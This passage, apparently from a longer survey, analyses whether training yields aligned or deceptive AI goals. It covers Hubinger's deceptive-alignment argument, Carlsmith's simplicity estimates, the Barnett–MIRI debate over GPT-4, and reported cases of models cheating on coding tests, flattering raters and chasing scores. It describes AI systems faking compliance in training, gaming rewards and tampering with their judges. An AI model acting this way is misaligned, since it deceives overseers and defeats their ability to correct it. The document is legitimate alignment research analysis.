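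Extra information can distinguish between goals that fit the same behavior. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are excellent, and she stays in the hand even though Bob's confidence suggests that his are better. Either she wants the money and is judging by her cards, or she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is judging by his confidence. Her decision fits both explanations, but looking at how her brain reached it might show which is right.

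People also interpret one another using shared assumptions, such as that someone who screams is probably suffering. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that they can't be derived from behaviour and simplicity alone. But a language model is trained on many examples of people applying them to one another, so it can learn to predict how people judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't show that such a model lacks a usable concept of what people want.

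A model might have several versions of the concept of what a person wants, such as "what she wants", "what she would say she wants" and "what an observer would conclude she wants". These often agree, so a pointer to any of them could fit most training data. But they can differ, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and judgements of rationality vary between cultures.

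### A rival that disambiguating examples may not remove

An ordinary proxy loses to the intended goal if training contains enough disambiguating examples. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger considers a rival that would also behave correctly in those cases. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only by fully understanding what its designers want. In CoinRun, for instance, the designers would already have moved the coin. He compares three kinds of model that could still perform perfectly:

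- An *internally aligned* model contains the intended goal itself.
- A *corrigibly aligned* model contains a pointer to what the designers want, and works out the details from its world model.
- A *deceptively aligned* model pursues some other goal, and complies in training because it expects this to help it achieve that goal later.

He likens them to Jesus, who shares God's values; Martin Luther, who studies the Bible so that he can follow it; and Blaise Pascal, who follows it to stay out of hell.

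All three behave identically in training, so they get the same loss. Which one emerges depends on the biases of training, and Hubinger considers two accounts of those biases. On the path-dependent account, the order in which a network learns things affects the solution it reaches. For example, copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalized very differently after being fine-tuned on the same data. On the other account, training reaches much the same simple solution whatever path it takes.

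In the path-dependent case, a model begins with rough proxies and improves its world model as it trains. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect those proxies before it understood that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely for a complex goal because improving the proxies brings diminishing gains in performance, so gradient descent would improve the world model at the same time.

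Once the world model represents the intended goal better than the proxies do, the system can perform better by using that representation, for example by replacing the proxies with a pointer to it. Getting the pointer exactly right is difficult. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. This is usually its mother, but if a person raises the duckling, it follows the person. Learning later what a mother duck is wouldn't correct this, because the duckling's pointer was never to "my mother". Similarly, an AI might learn to do whatever a particular person or the head of the company says. Gradient descent would have to correct each such error separately.

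The other way is to turn a proxy into a long-term goal. Suppose an agent that wants gold coins in the current game starts to want as many as it can ever collect. If it understands training, it can conclude that doing what its designers want will, for now, keep training from changing its goal, so that it can collect coins later. It then acts on everything it knows about the designers' wishes, and training doesn't have to correct a pointer to them. Hubinger considers this a short path to excellent performance, and therefore more likely than either of the others. Since any long-term goal would lead to the same behaviour, training then puts little pressure on the goal to change.

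This comparison assumes a lot about the agent at the moment its goal changes. Wanting coins over the long term improves performance only if the agent already understands training, plans far ahead, and expects compliance now to bring more coins later. Otherwise, gradient descent would not favor the longer-term goal.

The comparison may also overstate how hard pointers are to learn. The deceptive agent has to work out what its designers want in every training case, so its world model must contain something that answers that question correctly. A pointer to that would also perform perfectly. Hubinger's argument therefore holds only if it is harder for gradient descent to connect this concept to the agent's behaviour than to extend a proxy into the future. That may be true, but the duckling example doesn't show how much harder it would be.

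For the case where the path doesn't matter, Hubinger divides a model's complexity into three parts:

$$K(\text{model}) \approx K(\text{world model}) + K(\text{search procedure}) + K(\text{goal})$$

He assumes that all three kinds of model have the same world model and the same search procedure for finding good actions. An internally aligned model must contain a full description of the intended goal. A corrigibly aligned model needs the shortest pointer that always leads to the right answer. A deceptively aligned model needs only the simplest long-term goal available, which stays equally simple however complicated the intended goal becomes.

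A preference for fast computation would discourage deception, because a deceptive model must work out that compliance serves its goal before it can do each task. Hubinger doubts this preference is strong. In one set of translation models, the smallest ones that could fit the training data did worst on new data, so developers have good reason to use larger ones. This evidence is indirect, since a model's number of parameters isn't the same as the amount of reasoning it does for each answer.

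Hubinger concludes that training probably favours deception, but says nobody knows by how much. A fairly small change to training might overcome an advantage of 10 bits, while an advantage of 10,000 bits might require developers to redesign training completely.

More training cases of the usual kind wouldn't help, since the deceptive model passes them all. Developers could instead add fake opportunities to misbehave, which Hubinger expects to catch some early deceptive models. But Hubinger warns that training against these failures might only make a model more careful about when it misbehaves.

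### How large could the advantage be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate this advantage in *Simplicity arguments* (2023), part of a longer study of deceptive AI. He first separates three meanings of "simple". A model might be simple because a short program could do the same thing (description length), or because it uses few of the network's parameters. Some people also call an outcome simple just because it is likely, but in that sense "training favours simple goals" is true by definition and predicts nothing.

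Carlsmith mostly measures simplicity by the number of parameters a goal takes, because a network has a limited supply. If a goal takes fewer, more are left for other useful work, which is a reason to expect training to favour it. He also mentions Mingard's work on random networks, though he hasn't examined it closely. One common explanation of simplicity bias is that simple hypotheses may predict well because the world follows simple patterns. This explanation applies less well to goals, because unless there are objective moral truths, there is no correct goal for a simple guess to match.

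He then sets a rough upper limit on how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average. Even if a deceptive model didn't have to represent honesty at all, it would save only about a millionth of its parameters.

The saving would be much smaller, because a deceptive model also needs to understand honesty to fake it. The only difference is in the pointer to the goal, which can be short even when the concept is complicated. Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with "pleasure" at number 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese idea of imperfect beauty, at number 125,355. Writing those numbers takes 4 bits and 17 bits, a difference of 13. The difference would be zero if the model gave every entry a code of the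 same length.

Fifty bits are enough to give each of $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, its own number. If one parameter stores one bit, the simplest possible deceptive goal would save about 50 parameters out of a trillion compared with an average one. Carlsmith concludes that deceptive models can probably have simpler goals, but the difference may be very small.

Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on how training favours simplicity. If simpler goals win because they leave parameters free for other work, 50 parameters out of a trillion are negligible. But if training produces each model with probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about a quadrillion times as likely. Hubinger's analysis uses something like the second rule, which Carlsmith does not take for granted. Evidence from random networks gives this rule some support, but nobody has shown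 that it describes how later training selects between pointers in a pretrained model.

The second rule also leads to strange predictions. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal. If simplicity outweighs everything else, training a model on gold coins should give it that goal, even though hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith finds this implausible, and most accounts of deception assume a goal with some connection to training, such as collecting gold. One could reply that concepts are easier to point to when training makes them prominent, but this would apply to the intended goal too, which would reduce the deceptive model's advantage.

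The two halves of Hubinger's case are also hard to reconcile. In the path-dependent half, a deceptive model keeps whatever proxy it had when it began to comply, but in the other half, training keeps simplifying the goal. A model that understood this would have less reason to comply, because compliance might not protect its goal.

Carlsmith also questions the assumption that only the goal differs in complexity. A deceptive model has to reason about rewards, training and when to misbehave, which may take extra parameters as well as extra time. A few thousand extra parameters would far outweigh a 50-parameter saving from a simpler goal.

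### What if there is no slot for a goal?

These calculations treat a goal as a separate part that could be swapped without changing the rest of the model. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that trained networks probably don't have such a part. They argue that a system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. It is usually more efficient to train a whole network for one kind of task and let it take shortcuts. They regard a goal as a summary of behaviour, which comes from many habits that different situations trigger.

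Even an explicit internal objective may not describe what a system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. They think a very powerful version would be more likely to find odd plans that happen to score well, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, than to scheme against lawyers.

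They also dispute the step from "more goals are deceptive" to "training probably produces deception". According to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the general form of the argument is that if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. By the same reasoning, we should expect neural networks never to generalize. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those answers give wrong answers to most other sums, but networks still learn to add.

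This is a good objection to just counting goals. It is weaker against a version that gives simpler goals more weight, because simplicity bias helps explain why networks generalize at all. Belrose and Pope try to extend the parody to simplicity by arguing that a network could follow a very simple rule outside the training set, such as always answering zero. But a function that adds correctly on 992 problems and answers zero on the rest isn't simple, because it has to contain a list of those problems. The parody therefore doesn't refute the weighted argument, but that argument still requires a reason to think that a deceptive goal is simpler overall.

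Belrose and Pope give a reason to think deception is hard to learn. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, but a deceptive model has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that nobody is testing it. They put the chance that deception arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. This argument doesn't justify that much confidence, because a change that looks abrupt in the text may be gradual in the model's learned features if it already has a strong feature for "this is a test".

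The claim about slots also depends on the system. A language model that follows instructions can use the same knowledge to write a poem, plan a trip or debug a program, so its abilities are partly separate from its current task. The instruction works like the contents of a slot. Later training shapes how the model responds to instructions in general, and those responses could well come from a mixture of habits.

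If a trained system has no slot for a goal, comparing goals by the length of their pointers makes little sense, and Hubinger's account of deception loses much of its support. Ordinary proxies can still win without a slot, as they did in the networks trained on strings of bits. Belrose and Pope argue that a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. But they also call it a major open question which patterns in its training data will guide a system in an unfamiliar situation.

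## If a model understands human values, will training make it pursue them?

In 2023 the argument over simple and complex goals came to focus on GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that March. GPT-4 answered moral questions sensibly and usually did what people asked. People disagreed about whether this was a reason to be more hopeful about alignment. The answer depended partly on what researchers at MIRI had predicted, and much of the dispute was about those predictions.

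### What did GPT-4 change?

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) claimed that GPT-4 had made the *value identification problem* look easier than MIRI had suggested. He understood this part of alignment as finding a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it was good, and generally get a reasonable answer.

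Barnett distinguished such a function from an AI that merely understands human values. A system might know exactly what people want but lie about it or stay silent, which would make its knowledge useless to a designer. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly and tended to follow an instruction's intended meaning over its literal one. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that alignment as a whole was easy.

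For the history, he pointed to a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares retold the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom's goal left out everything else Mickey cared about. Soares treated finding the right objective and getting a system to maximize it as separate tasks, both hard.

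One commenter put Barnett's point in terms of program length, and Barnett accepted the summary. Human values may be complex, but they have a short description conditional on GPT-4, because a very short piece of code can now call GPT-4 and ask it what is good.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of values mattered because all that information has to get into a system's *preferences*. In a 2024 comment, he used 13,333 bits as an example and added that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose about the same problem. The Outcome Pump in his burning-building story isn't an AI and predicts nothing, so the story couldn't have been about an AI that fails to understand people. He added a note saying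 this to the top of the original essay in May 2024.

He allowed that supplying the bits might be easy, for instance by having people answer 13,333 yes-or-no questions. The story concerned only how many bits the preferences need. But he didn't think better predictions brought anyone much closer to getting those bits into the preferences. He compared such progress to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need ball bearings but was never held up by a lack of good ones.

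Soares recalled predicting, in late 2021 or early 2022, that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. An earlier paper of his had stated that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. He also doubted that answers to everyday dilemmas contain enough information. It is easy to know that you should call an ambulance for a woman in labour, but he thinks the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", and that ordinary people can't do this directly either. Careful people might do it indirectly, by specifying a process for working out what they value. But if that process relied on a language model's imitation of human reflection, small errors in the imitation could grow into large differences in the result.

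Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, objected to the short program. He argued that code that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context for the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and share its world model. That is an advantage, but in both cases the program only obtains an answer, and something else has to make the system act on it.

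### Which claims survive?

MIRI's researchers did not predict that a superintelligence would misunderstand human values, and Barnett never said they had. His narrower historical claim is partly right. A 2017 Arbital entry described the ideal solution to value identification as a function from a physical description of the universe to its true value, and noted that every formal proposal for finding one had failed, so MIRI did present the missing function as a serious problem. But the entry's standard was people's true value "in all its glory", whereas Barnett's was the judgement of an ordinary person.

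Much of the disagreement arises because "human values" can mean either what people say when asked or what they would conclude after long, well-informed reflection. GPT-4 approximates the first fairly well, but it provides the second only if it can also work out where that reflection would lead.

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good at language before it could match people at science. According to a later review of Barnett's post, it seemed in 2007 that only a superintelligence could put human values into a convenient form, and by then it would be too late to use them. Now a much weaker system can do it, so designers can use the result while they still control the training.

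The expectation that AI would behave like a literal-minded genie has held up worst. Looking back after a year, Barnett described a common expectation from around 2015 that designers would give an AI a fixed goal, such as a formula or the sentence "make as many paperclips as you can", and the AI would pursue it to a destructive extreme. Language models seldom treat ordinary instructions this way. Bensinger replied that the example of a broom told to fill a cauldron was about how hard it is to rank all outcomes so that the top-ranked one completes a small task and does no serious harm, not about the broom misunderstanding the word "fill". But developers now train models to do small tasks without writing down any such ranking. MIRI therefore has to argue that this approach will fail later, when systems make plans that people can't check.

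These models normally carry out instructions as well as understand them, so "it knows but doesn't care" is not a good description of how they behave. But some models, when asked for a poem that didn't rhyme, wrote one that did, although they could probably have explained the difference.

Ordinary behaviour doesn't settle what a model is pursuing. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be hiding its motives, or predicting morality without caring about it. He finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as one would expect in a person. But a model that says what raters approve of would give nearly the same everyday answers, and that explanation is no more complicated. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in essentially different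 ways, and so generalize differently.

The exchange also exposed a weakness in one use of the complexity thesis. Suppose designers had no influence over an AI's goal, and training drew it at random with a preference for short descriptions. A particular goal that takes $N$ bits to describe would then have a probability of roughly

$$2^{-N}$$

For 13,333 bits this is about 1 in $10^{4014}$, but even for 30 bits it is less than one in a billion. A designer with no influence would almost certainly fail to get the intended goal even if it were very simple, so the pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on values being complex. Complexity makes a difference only if designers have enough influence to pick out a simple goal but not a complicated one. The question is then how much of the goal their training data can determine.

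### Are wrong preferences harder to correct than wrong beliefs?

Bensinger argues that it is harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it understand them, because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about biochemistry and economics too, and its predictions will fail. But an AI could be excellent at all three while placing no value on human welfare.

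Designers can give an AI a detailed picture of the world economy by supplying good methods of reasoning and some basic knowledge, and it can find out the rest. But no amount of skill at economics would lead it to *value* a particular state of the economy. Bensinger therefore sees the complexity of human values as multiplying a difficulty that would exist anyway. He adds that an AI with half the abilities it needs has every reason to acquire the rest, while one with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half.

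Suppose a model has learned to calculate logarithms, but a quirk of its training data has also taught it that the answer nearly always starts with a 2. When it designs a suspension bridge, this habit makes the simulated bridge behave absurdly in a storm. The model can trace the problem back to the logarithm and correct it without help from its trainers.

Suppose that training meant to make a model kind also rewarded it for flattering the raters, and the model came to want people to depend on it. It may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't cause any simulation to fail. Whether the model tries to get rid of the desire depends on what else it wants. It might decide to stop flattering people, or to stop being kind.

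People similarly correct some evolved responses but not others. A rush of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but not pass a maths test, so nervous students learn to calm themselves. Evolution also made people enjoy sex because it led to children. People who use contraception know this, but most of them don't think their enjoyment of sex needs correcting.

The difference is largest over a long period of use. If a flaw in a model's abilities causes a visible failure in 1% of tasks, the chance that it stays hidden for 500 independent tasks is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The model would detect a failure caused by a flaw in its values only if that flaw conflicts with other values it has; otherwise, someone else has to detect it.

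A good objection to this asymmetry is that the training loss penalizes whatever the designers choose. If half the training cases test how a model behaves towards people, bad behaviour increases the loss as much as ignorance does. A model that learns "never lie", without the exception for lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, will do worse on cases that test the exception. Training then pushes it towards learning the exception, contrary to Bensinger's claim about half of human values. Similarly, the networks trained on bit strings learned the core feature after the spurious one.

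The asymmetry comes from the source of the feedback and isn't a general law about beliefs and preferences. After training ends, a system's observations continue to correct its beliefs, including in situations that no designer imagined. Feedback on its preferences has to come from people, who can make mistakes or stop giving it. Some cases can't be in the data at all. Bensinger notes that if an AI destroyed the world, nobody would be left to mark it down.

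The asymmetry is also narrower for a system whose goal refers to its world model. What people want is a fact about them, so evidence corrects the system's beliefs about it. If the system has a pointer to "what these people want", its goal will become more accurate as it learns more about them, though nothing corrects the pointer itself. But the same is true of a pointer to "what these people will approve of", and a system with that pointer gets better at winning approval as it learns, without gaining any reason to want anything else.

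A desire to accept correction, such as the corrigibility Harms proposes, would let people keep giving feedback after training, which would remove much of the asymmetry. But designers would first have to instil this desire and make it strong enough to outweigh the system's other desires.

### What if the intended goal doesn't score best?

The intended goal may fit the training data worse than a proxy does, although the argument from simplicity usually assumes that it fits at least as well. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a sincere one, and a program that doesn't work may pass an automatic test. A system with the intended goal would pass up these chances for extra reward, so training would favour a system that took them.

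The difference can also be much less obvious. An AI with something like human empathy that has to solve ten million calculus problems might spend a little of its reasoning on whether this is the best thing it could be doing, or on whether its overseers think well of it. A less humanlike AI that cared only about solving the problems would score slightly higher.

A goal that scores worse can lose however simple it is. Recall Marty and colleagues' cost, $L(p)+N\cdot D(p)$, which adds a rule's length to the cost of its errors over $N$ examples. Suppose the intended goal is 1,000 bits *shorter* than the proxy, but mistakes in the grading cost it 0.01 extra bits per example. The two are equal when

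$$0.01\,N = 1{,}000$$

which gives $N=100{,}000$. After that the proxy is cheaper, and every further batch of the same data increases its lead. With a simpler proxy and accurate labels, more disambiguating examples eventually favour the intended goal. Here, more data makes things worse.

A good world model doesn't help either. If it makes both goals easy to point to and so shrinks the intended goal's advantage from 1,000 bits to 20, the proxy overtakes the intended goal after only 2,000 examples.

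This problem is also separate from Hubinger's account of deception, in which the aligned models and the deceptive one all perform perfectly in training. If the grading contains mistakes, an aligned model can't score perfectly.

Training still produces capable systems from flawed data, because capability helps reduce almost any loss. If someone accidentally replaced a set of weather records with Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be poor at reciting the weather but would still know more than before. Even a model that learns to fool its grader becomes more capable if the grader is hard to fool. Few losses incidentally reward good values. This gap between capability and values probably widens as developers rely more on long tasks that give an AI a lot of freedom, because they find it harder to predict which behaviour will score best.

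How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage. Training can stop slightly short of the best achievable reward, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof, so an intended goal can persist despite a small disadvantage, just as a proxy can. If moral worries took up an extra 0.03% of a system's reasoning, the resulting loss of reward might well be small enough. The loss from raters' general preference for agreeable answers would probably be too large, because that preference affects so many cases.

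The strength of the objection also depends on which goal the designers intend. An AI that wants to follow instructions as people mean them has no reason to daydream while doing calculus, since its designers want the problems solved. It loses reward only when the grading doesn't match what they meant. The objection is therefore strongest against attempts to give an AI a complete human-like morality. For more modest goals, its strength depends mostly on how often the grading is wrong, which designers can reduce.

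In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal, whereas a model that flatters its raters may have learned exactly what it was rewarded for. These problems need different remedies. Moving the coin in some levels helps the CoinRun agent, but giving the same raters more cases in which flattery and honesty conflict could make the flattery worse. Designers also can't always see the danger by reading the training data. In Qureshi's interview, Evans discusses data that would have passed a very thorough safety audit and still had dangerous effects.

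### Does judgement generalize further than action?

Supporters of the reward-model argument, including Barnett, expect alignment to generalize *further* than capabilities because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Another reason is that a judge that is unsure about an outcome can treat it as bad and usually lose little. An agent in an uncertain world has no equally safe default, since it has to explore and take some risks to get anything done.

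Another reason is that people seldom mistake a terrible situation for a good one, though they often fail to get what they want or don't know what they want. Some researchers who train language models with continuing human feedback also suspect that reward models usually generalize better than the models that write the answers.

Caution protects a judge only when the judge recognizes that it is unsure. Suppose a judge confidently approves one bad plan in 10,000. This hardly matters if it sees only a few hundred plans. But an agent that searched through 100,000 bad plans for the highest score would find about ten, on average, that the judge approves. People likewise rarely mistake bad situations for good ones unless someone is trying to fool them, as in fraud.

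Both sides could also be right, because they are partly discussing different things. A model's judgement of what people want may carry over to new situations extremely well while its actions follow some other goal. That judgement will guide its actions only if training connects the two.

Barnett proposes making that connection by using good judges during training. He expects that supervisors can stay in control and grade accurately, with help from tools that have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky objects that a judge always has to exist physically. If a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces the reward. Barnett thinks careful supervision can mostly avoid this problem. So they disagree largely about whether judges can stay accurate and protected from tampering as the systems they grade become more capable.

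### Models that understand the task and pursue the score

Evidence from recent models supports the distinction between judging and acting. In OpenAI's experiment on beneficial traits, the baseline model did very well on general alignment questions but badly on a test of whether it would cheat on impossible coding tasks. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but a model that answers the alignment questions well presumably knows that users don't want fake solutions.

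METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the main goal of a group of misbehaving OpenAI agents was to learn how their work would be scored.

A model could learn to pursue high scores in two ways. Its training may have rewarded cheating, so the model learned to do what was rewarded. Or the reward may have been accurate, and the model learned "get a high score" rather than "do the task properly" because both goals called for the same behaviour in every case. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how often cheating was rewarded during training and whether the model keeps cheating once it is no longer rewarded.

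In the OpenAI experiment, training on conversations about health reduced the cheating even though the grading of coding tasks wasn't corrected. This suggests that other training can partly change what a model pursues when it codes, while the coding rewards remain flawed.

Training a model to be more capable can also undo its good behaviour. *Selective Generalization* (2025) reports a consistent trade-off between improving a model's capabilities and maintaining its alignment, and finds that mixing alignment examples into the training data is not enough to prevent the damage. According to the same paper, Anthropic noted in its Claude 4 documentation that training on AI safety data had made the model's alignment worse.

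If the asymmetry between beliefs and preferences holds, long training on unrelated tasks should keep improving a model's abilities while its values drift. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports encouraging results from methods Claude devised to reduce bad behaviour. However, the paper does not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where the asymmetry implies they would be most at risk.
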